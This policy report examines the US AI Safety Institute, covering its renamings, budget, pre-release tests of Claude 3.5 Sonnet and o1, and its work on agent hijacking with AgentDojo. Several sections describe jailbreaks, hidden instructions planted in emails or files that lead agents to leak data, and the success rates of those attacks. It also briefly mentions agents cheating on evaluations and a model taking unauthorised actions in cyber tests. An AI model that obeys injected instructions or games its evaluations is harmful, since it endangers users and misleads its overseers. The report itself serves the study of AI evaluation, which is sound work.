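# Should the US AI Safety Institute be kept, and what is lost when a government AI evaluator loses its technical staff

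## What the institute is and what keeping it could mean

The United States government has a small office that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The office began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Because it has remained the same office in the same agency, this report calls it "the institute" throughout.

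In December 2026 the institute still exists, but it has no permanent director. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that the White House wanted its officials to report informally to one of the president's own offices. The account of the reporting line came from two former officials who would not give their names. If their account is right, the institute could continue to exist but lose much of what makes it useful.

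### Frontier models and how to test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best of them can write software, answer expert questions in biology or law, and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Models gain these abilities by training on a very large body of data, not by being programmed with each one, so the developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. Newer models also keep replacing the leading ones, so a tester who understood those of 2024 has to start again with those of 2026.

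To evaluate a model, testers need the developer to let them use it. If they test it before its public release, this is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The testers set tasks whose results they can check, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and compare the scores with those of earlier models. Some questions also need human subjects, as in an "uplift" study, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice from November, invites public comment on draft guidance for such studies.

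Testers also attack the safeguards, the measures a developer adds so that the model refuses or blocks harmful uses, using "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get round a refusal. They must measure capability separately, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens looks much like one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore often give the institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same release put the institute's total at more than 40 evaluations, but outsiders cannot check that number because some of the models were still unreleased.

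*A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gave two main reasons for a government to test models that companies already test themselves. Companies in a race can skimp on protection against serious risks, and only a government agency has the standing to bring everyone together and settle how to measure those risks. NIST has a precedent for this in facial recognition. Since 2017, it has tested software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked the products by accuracy. ABC News compared government AI testing to car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison is limited because the car regulator also sets binding standards.

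Even if it trusts the companies, the government also needs someone on its own side who can tell whether a technical claim is true, because it makes its own decisions about AI, such as which models to buy and which to keep from foreign buyers. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and a private tester would find it hard to reproduce the institute's access to it. The institute's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

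The case for keeping the institute has weak points. Brookings conceded in March 2025 that a 2024 RAND study had found some evidence that the models of the time gave would-be weapon makers no more help than the internet did. That point is much weaker now, at least for cyberattacks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in the ability to carry out large attacks autonomously. The worry that testing could delay new models has held up better. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow releases no matter who runs it.

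### Legal basis, powers and money

The Commerce Department created the institute by announcement on 1 November 2023. No statute established it, and in March 2025 Brookings described its footing as temporary. The department can rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Congress. It has changed the name twice, most recently after a presidential order of September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the order, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Marine Corps guidance on the order, described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, applies the new term to the same technologies as the legal definition of AI.

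Codifying the institute would mean establishing it in statute, so that only Congress could abolish it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* noted in July 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had called for codification.

The institute is part of NIST, alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme. In March, slides from NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the institute. Only two, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries, were about security. The others were domestic adoption, conditions for American AI abroad, and competition with China. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also mixes security with other aims. The institute is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity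 and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in foreign systems. But the same small office is also to advocate for the firms whose products it evaluates, as industry's main point of contact in government and by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

The institute has no power to compel anyone, and it cannot delay or forbid a model's release. It relies on signed, voluntary agreements under which companies give it access to their models with no legal duty to do so. The government did block two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks in June 2026 (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*), but the Commerce Department formally made that decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged that the institute played only a peripheral part in it, although the institute appears to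 have tested one of the models days earlier. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House that September is also voluntary, and the companies themselves hire the outside auditors under the timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The institute has information to offer. A developer may fix a flaw the testers find, an official may act on a result, and a buyer may read a report if there is one.

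The institute's budget is modest. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) put the ceiling for its first year of funding at $10 million, and ABC News gave the same annual figure in November 2026, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. Proposals to raise the budget include IFP's costed plan of up to $84 million and the nearly $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks likely, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

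The best available descriptions of the institute's staff size are verbal. NIST tells job applicants that the institute's teams are small, with offices in Washington and San Francisco, and ABC News in November 2026 called the whole division tiny. The budget sets a rough limit on staff numbers. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads (an assumed figure), $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. This estimate excludes staff on loan from elsewhere.

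### Names and dates

The table's information on the appointment of the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the month of the first renaming comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. The planned transfer of staff in October 2026 comes from CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information.

| Date | Name in use | Event | Source |
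|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | AISI | Commerce Department announces the institute | Brookings |
| February 2024 | AISI | Elizabeth Kelly becomes director | EA Crux Project |
| August 2024 | AISI | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements | Brookings |
| November–December 2024 | AISI | Institute publishes evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Brookings |
| June 2025 | CAISI | Commerce Department renames the institute | EA Crux Project |
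| April 2026 | CAISI | Collin Burns, newly made director, leaves within days; Chris Fall succeeds him | MeriTalk |
| May 2026 | CAISI | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| June 2026 | CAISI | Administration officials tell the institute to stop publishing model assessments | Hindustan Times |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Fall resigns; NIST director Arvind Raman is to act in his place | MeriTalk |
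| Autumn 2026 | CAISSI | Third name, after the September order on "super intelligence" | ExecutiveGov |
| 12 October 2026 | CAISSI | Report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | CNA |
| 24 November 2026 | CAISSI | Draft guidance on uplift studies goes out for comment | NIST |
| 3 December 2026 | CAISSI | White House and accord companies set dates for auditors and internal controls | CNA |

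### Three meanings of "maintained"

A promise to keep the institute might mean only that the office survives in name, with a web page and a line in NIST's budget. By that standard, nothing has gone wrong since 2023. A stronger promise would also keep people able to test a frontier model and access to models worth testing. The strongest would also keep the institute independent, so that its testers reach their findings without instruction from anyone with a stake in the result and are free to publish them.

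An institute can keep some of its abilities while losing others. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the institute was still evaluating models and working with other agencies after the order to stop issuing public reports. It had kept at least some of its ability to do the work but lost much of its ability to inform the public. Conversely, an institute that was free to publish but had no agreements with the companies could report only on models that anyone can already obtain.

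"Stopped publishing" is also a little too simple. The guidance on uplift studies appeared in November, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. But an American administration can accept guidance on methods and assessments of Chinese products more easily than an unflattering report on an American company, so the institute's right to publish has to be judged by whether it can release such a report.

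People disagree about how much the institute's independence matters. The institute belongs to the executive branch, and a president can reasonably expect to direct it. Some people told ABC News that closeness to the White House could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, and secrecy would leave outsiders with no good way to tell whether this had happened.

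### The four parts of technical capacity

Technical capacity lets a government judge AI systems for itself. It helps to divide this capacity into people, access, methods and trust, because a government can lose one and keep the others for a while, and because they take very different lengths of time to rebuild.

The institute's technical staff are specialists who understand both AI models and a field where those models could cause harm. A biologist on the team, for example, can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory or only sounds plausible. These specialists are hard to hire because they are scarce, AI companies also want them, and the institute requires American citizenship and in-person work. When one resigns, the institute immediately loses most of what that person knows.

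Access to a model includes early versions, versions without safeguards, and enough time before the release date for a finding to change something. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company can stop cooperating. The government can also unsettle these arrangements. Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had the institute take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

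Methods are the test tasks, the rules for scoring them and the statistics that show whether a difference between two models is real. They are the part of the institute that is easiest to preserve in writing. The report NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. But methods need revision. A test no longer separates new models once they all pass it, and the institute's research blog describes AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Without people to revise them, even good protocols would probably be out of date within a year or two.

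The institute needs the trust of several groups. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off has to trust the testers not to leak it. Intelligence agencies have to trust them with secrets, and foreign partners such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested jointly with the American institute, need to think its work is sound. The public has to believe the results. These demands can conflict, because the public wants details that companies want kept private. Trust is also the hardest thing for the institute to restore with money. A larger budget can pay for staff and computing within months, but the institute has to earn a reputation for fairness over a series of cases.

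### The main positions

One camp, which includes IFP, Obernolte and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), wants to keep the institute and enlarge it. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government's current capabilities, including the institute's, lack the resources and authority to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded laboratory under the Commerce Department.

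Others would keep it as a security and standards office that helps industry without regulating it. The Commerce Department took this position in a 2025 statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

Another view is that the work belongs in the White House or with the security agencies. In the report CNA carried, a White House official defended the planned October 2026 transfer by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

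The remaining position is to leave testing to the companies and to private evaluators such as METR, which tests developers' models from outside. The September accord is close to this position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a firmer arrangement, with an independent, industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. NDTV pointed out that the institute already has the job of setting technical standards and evaluating AI systems.

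## Testing company models before release, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 onwards

For most of its first year, the institute had no agreement with any company to test unreleased models. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding that allowed such testing.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute, working closely with UK AISI, planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

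NIST's announcement gave no minimum testing period, no definition of a major model and no rule about who decides what to publish. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company that hands over a model three days before launch has kept its word.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their initial findings before its release on 22 October 2024. They published the results four weeks later, on 19 November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' access only as "a limited period", so the public doesn't know whether they had days or weeks.

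The joint technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives more detail on how the testers used their time. Staff first ran trials on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that might be holding the model back. They corrected the prompts and the surrounding software, then ran the full tests. The practice stage matters because a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak, and officials could wrongly find the low score reassuring.

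In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools and take a series of steps on its own. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the tools. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output so the model could choose its next step. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

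The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes also tested three publicly available models: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. This let them check whether the new model gave a would-be attacker anything that existing models did not.

The American institute's cyber test used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge the model has to find a hidden string of text, for example by exploiting a flaw in a program, so a computer can score the answer. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, and the testers counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is generous to the model, but it is appropriate because a real attacker needs only one success and can often see when an attempt has worked.

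The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours.

UK AISI used 47 challenges it chose itself. It had 32 of them written privately, which lowers the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Experts graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. An "apprentice" challenge requires one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

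The American institute tested the upgraded Sonnet's biology skills with part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that comes with scores from PhD-level scientists. The model did clearly worse than the scientists on planning DNA cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, once the testers had given it suitable software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

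The American institute tested the upgraded Sonnet's ability to do AI development with nine tasks that required making another machine-learning model better or faster. Scores ran from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best reference model, but the difference from the older Sonnet was not statistically significant. Both institutes also found that the model's safeguards often failed under deliberate attack, as earlier research had found with other companies' systems.

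### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the two institutes published their results on 18 December. As before, they had a limited period of access and shared initial findings with the company before release. This time they tested the model on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and published no test of safeguards. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models.

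US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1, supplied by OpenAI, that lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors and ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They warned that a version better adapted to using tools might have scored higher.

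The table gives the two reports' main scores in percent. Each model's score should be read alongside that of the best reference model in the same report.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American institute: 40 Cybench challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK AISI: cyber challenges for technical non-experts | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
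| UK AISI: cyber challenges for apprentices | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| American institute: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The November and December scores in each row are not directly comparable, because they come from separate experiments. The upgraded Sonnet, for example, scored 36% on the British apprentice challenges in the first report and 46% in the second, where it was the best reference model. The institutes had adjusted their methods in between, and in November they had tested a pre-release version. There were also only 13 or 14 apprentice challenges, so one more success raises the score by seven or eight points.

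On Cybench, o1 did better than every reference model, solving every challenge that any of them had solved and three more, all in cryptography. The standard error on each score was about eight percentage points, so a different set of 40 challenges could have given a noticeably different gap. On the British cyber challenges, o1 scored below the upgraded Sonnet. Overall, the institutes judged o1 to be largely on par with the reference models, apart from its extra cryptography ability.

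Multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones, so the American institute rewrote 200 of the biology test's sequence questions without options. The models generally did worse on them. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, however, such as a length of 380 where the correct one was 379. Strict marking gives no credit for such an answer, although a scientist might find it good enough to work with.

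Both reports carry a notice that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with more time and money might get more out of the same model. UK AISI could not give an upper limit for o1's abilities. The American institute was unsure how much real danger o1's biology scores indicated, because it had no laboratory studies of people working with the model. NIST's draft guidance of November 2026 on uplift studies is an attempt to address that lack of evidence.

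The reports are now more useful as a record of method than for their scores, which are out of date. Another team can see which tasks the testers used, how they scored them and what went wrong.

NIST's summaries mention no change to either model as a result of the tests. The published American tests also used public collections of tasks, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have run themselves. A sceptic could fairly ask what the government contributed apart from its independence.

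### What other agencies add

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US AI Safety Institute with its cyber tests of o1, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

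The cyber specialists read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. A score of 45% doesn't include those judgments. Competition organisers design their puzzles to have a solution, but a real network may have no way in. Someone who has studied actual intrusions can look at where a model got stuck and judge whether a human attacker would have needed help there.

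The institute has a standing arrangement for this kind of help, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. MeriTalk reported its announcement on 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results came out. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also takes part, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

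Government specialists know things that a company does not, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A developer can write questions to test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but its staff can't reliably mark the answers, because some of the correct ones are secret. They may also not know which questions to ask. A detail that looks harmless to a software engineer could be the one that a weapons programme most needs, and a list of such details would itself be secret. A weapons scientist with the right clearance can question the model in a classified setting, judge its replies, and tell the company which kinds of conversation to block without explaining the physics.

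Anthropic has worked on a version of this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier, a program that sorts conversations to identify attempts at nuclear misuse. Anthropic was already using it on conversations with Claude and reported that early data suggested it was working well, but included no outside measurement to support that claim.

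The NNSA project is good evidence that government knowledge is valuable, but weaker evidence for the institute, since Anthropic did this work with the NNSA. The argument for the institute has to be about coordination. Without the institute, each company would have to approach several agencies separately, and each agency would need its own engineers who could run an unreleased model and draw out its full capabilities. The institute can provide one team of engineers and bring in a biologist or weapons scientist when a test needs one. That division of labour seems sensible, although the best public example of it is still the expert reading of the o1 transcripts.

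### Joint security work on products in 2025

The benefits to companies became more concrete in 2025, when the institute moved from measuring what models could do to looking for flaws in products. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work on 12 September that year.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration with the institute in July on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped the institute's team learn how the system fitted together, and the team attacked the product after its release. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

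The team at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It changed its mind after further analysis, which drew on both conventional cybersecurity and knowledge of how AI agents fail. A tester trained in only one of these fields, or with too little time, might well have dismissed the flaws as harmless. This is probably the best illustration of why a government evaluator needs its own specialists and can't rely on standard tests alone.

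According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US and UK institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, which are meant to catch attempts to get round its models' safeguards. This included tests on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The institutes found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its defences and, in one case, to redesign them.

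Anthropic gave the testers versions of a model with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards. It also gave them documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and let them see how the classifiers scored each attempt. At critical stages, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day. Anthropic concluded that continuing work finds more complex problems than a single evaluation can, because outside testers need time to learn a system. Both institutes had made a similar complaint about their limited time with Sonnet and o1.

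It is hard to say how much credit the American institute deserves. OpenAI described the two governments' work separately and credited UK AISI with separate tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic mostly wrote of "government red-teamers" without saying which government employed them.

The companies also chose what to disclose. NIST's statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirmed that the institute had helped identify security issues, but referred readers to the companies' websites for the details. Both companies had reason to present the partnership as a success, but neither gains much by admitting that outsiders broke its defences, and OpenAI's account of the two flaws is specific enough to be credible. The evidence is still limited, because a less cooperative company could have had the same testing and told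 the public nothing.

### The agreements of 2026

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of companies with agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the institute had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's stated purpose had shifted. In 2024 it wrote about safety research and about working with UK AISI to give feedback on safety improvements. In its May 2026 release, it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, and did not mention UK AISI. The shift does not seem to have made the tests shallower, since the agreements now supported work in classified settings.

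Agreements with more companies also make comparison easier. A tester who sees models from five developers can tell whether a new ability is limited to one company's models or is appearing in all of them. No company can make that comparison itself, because it can't test its rivals' unreleased models. But the institute still depended on the companies' consent to test their models.

### How many evaluations

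NIST says the institute had completed "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, including tests both before and after a model's release. Some people have wrongly repeated this figure as the number of published reports.

NIST did not say how many evaluations it has published, and there seems to be no reliable total. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are public, as are the institute's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models. These are far fewer than 40, but the difference can't be treated as the exact number of secret reports, because NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. The Sonnet exercise covered four subjects, so it might count as one evaluation or four.

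The total is also a poor measure of performance, because it counts an afternoon with a standard set of questions the same as months of work on a product. If the institute wants credit for the number, it could publish a list with the date and subject of each test and whether the company changed anything afterwards. Most of that would reveal little about any individual model, though a developer might object if the list named a model it had not announced.

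### Who gains from a voluntary test

A serious objection from critics is that a company that volunteers for testing can tell customers and politicians that the government has examined its model, while controlling which model the government sees, when and for how long. Schwartz raised this in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* when OpenAI first offered access. He thought a government "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win trust, and warned that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could defeat the institute's purpose.

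The launches of 2024 give the objection some support. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint government testing of the upgraded Sonnet, but the institutes did not publish their own report, which warned against treating the results as a sign of safety, until 19 November. OpenAI's system card for o1, which described the model's safety testing, also mentioned the institutes' evaluations but left out the results. Neither company made a false claim, but the public knew about the government tests for a few weeks in Sonnet's case, and about two weeks in o1's, before it could read the findings.

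The best evidence on control comes from Britain, where UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation in much the same way. In June 2024, before the American agreements, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that UK AISI had probably received only shallow access to the original version of that model. He inferred this from what Anthropic had left unsaid, so it is not strong evidence. In a more troubling case in September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relied on a *Financial Times* report.

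UK AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and had recently reported that it took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Ticong did not establish a link between that report and the refusal, or why Anthropic had treated the new model differently. The British government stressed that cooperation with the company continued. Even if the reason was innocent, the episode shows that a long and productive relationship does not give a government the right to see the next model.

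Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that the realistic alternative, until Congress passes a law, is no access. They can add that OpenAI's users were safer after the institute found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, even if the company's reputation also benefited, and that Anthropic gave its testers much deeper access in 2025 than Stein-Perlman thought UK AISI had been given a year earlier. Government also learns from the testing. UK AISI said its own security testing was meant to equip governments to understand the risks as well as to help developers.

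OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and build up the institute to do it. A company that wanted only a government endorsement would have little reason to ask for a more capable evaluator. But OpenAI made the request as part of its case for a single national set of rules, which would presumably suit it better than a different law in every state.

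The reply seems right about the value of the work, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about control, which only a legal duty to provide access would settle. The institute can do more about borrowed credibility, even under voluntary agreements, by publishing its findings on the day of release or soon after and stating how long it had access and which version it tested. Readers could then check what a company says about government testing against the institute's own account, whereas they have only the company's description when the institute publishes nothing.

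## The research consortium and the work with universities

Outside researchers wrote many of the tasks in the institute's 2024 tests. A small office can't write a test for every risk, so it needs a steady supply from outside. In February 2024 NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium as a formal channel for this work. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry", FedScoop reported.

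### Members, working groups and output

Organisations applied to join by writing to NIST about the expertise, products, data or models they could offer. NIST accepted letters for 75 days, received more than 600, and launched the consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members. The first members included Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Bank of America, American University's business school and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions (NIST, 2024).

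Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under such a contract, but not money. A university that joins therefore has to pay for its own researchers' time.

The members worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models. They first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then they numbered more than 290, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members presented findings on a voluntary template for reporting how an organisation manages AI risks, ideas for better tests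 of whether models help with chemical or biological weapons, and an assessment of safeguards against misuse. The template seems to have been the closest to finished.

There is little public evidence of what this work produced. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* criticized NIST in May 2026 for not sharing records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because NIST did give a short account of the Maryland meeting, but NIST had promised at the launch that the work would be "open and transparent". By October 2026, NIST was offering the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

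The consortium's record only partly supports Brookings' case for government as a convener. NIST got almost 300 organisations to sign up, which a private body might have struggled to do, but it is hard to find a measurement that they agreed on.

In September 2024 the AI Safety Institute's leaders and staff met researchers from universities including Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, along with civil society groups. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals. Participants asked for a clearer mission. They worried that AI companies' secrecy about how they develop and train models would limit the quality of the institute's evaluations. They also wanted to know whether developers changed later models in response to test results.

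Some also thought the institute was testing the wrong thing. One participant argued that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on how the model interacts with people and its surroundings. On this view, testers should also study AI systems in use, such as those in a water supply, and should include social scientists. For example, participants said, a tester who misses the nuances of a less widely represented language could miss a way to jailbreak the model in it. These points are reasonable, but such a small institute could hardly have done all of this work. It made some sense for it to concentrate on tests that needed government knowledge or early access, and to leave much of the rest to universities.

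### AgentDojo, from Zurich to NIST

The institute's work on "agent hijacking", published in January 2025, is a better-documented example of how it used academic research. An attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent reads during a task. The agent may follow them, because the user's instructions and the outside material reach the model as a single input. It might then send the user's private files to a stranger.

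Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had built AgentDojo, a free set of tests for this problem. It simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each test, the agent is working on a legitimate task when it comes across data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the institute's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo. They fixed errors in the existing tests and connected the software to Inspect, UK AISI's free program for running evaluations. They also added tests for three harms that mattered to the government and that AgentDojo had not covered: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending deceptive emails to the user's contacts.

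They then tested an agent that used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on the original tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that the institute and UK AISI wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so the attacks were not just tailored to the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

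The 11% figure was accurate for known attacks, but a real attacker would study the product and look for new ones. A buyer who relied on that figure instead of the 81% would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

The institute also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always succeed. The rise to only 80% suggests that some attacks nearly always failed while others succeeded easily, which supports NIST's advice to look at each task's result as well as the average.

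Other researchers can reuse the work. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is the public record of the extended software, and UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page offers a version in the British institute's evaluation library, with credit to the American institute.

About a year later, the institute took part in a much larger study with UK AISI, several AI companies and Gray Swan, an AI security company that had run a public hacking competition. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. The attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not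 true.

The institute contributed to the methods of analysis and in return was to receive data from the competition, including the attack strategies. This was a good exchange for a small team, which could hardly have produced a quarter of a million attack attempts itself.

However, neither project depended on the institute. ETH Zurich had written AgentDojo, Gray Swan had run the competition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for almost three months when the institute published its hijacking results. A university team could have run a similar experiment. The AgentDojo work is good evidence that the institute's staff were competent, since they quickly found a serious weakness in a respected test, but weaker evidence that only a government could have found it.

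### The revised agreement of March 2025

Two months after the AgentDojo results, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped references to tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. Under the new agreement, one working group would develop testing tools to strengthen America's position in AI abroad.

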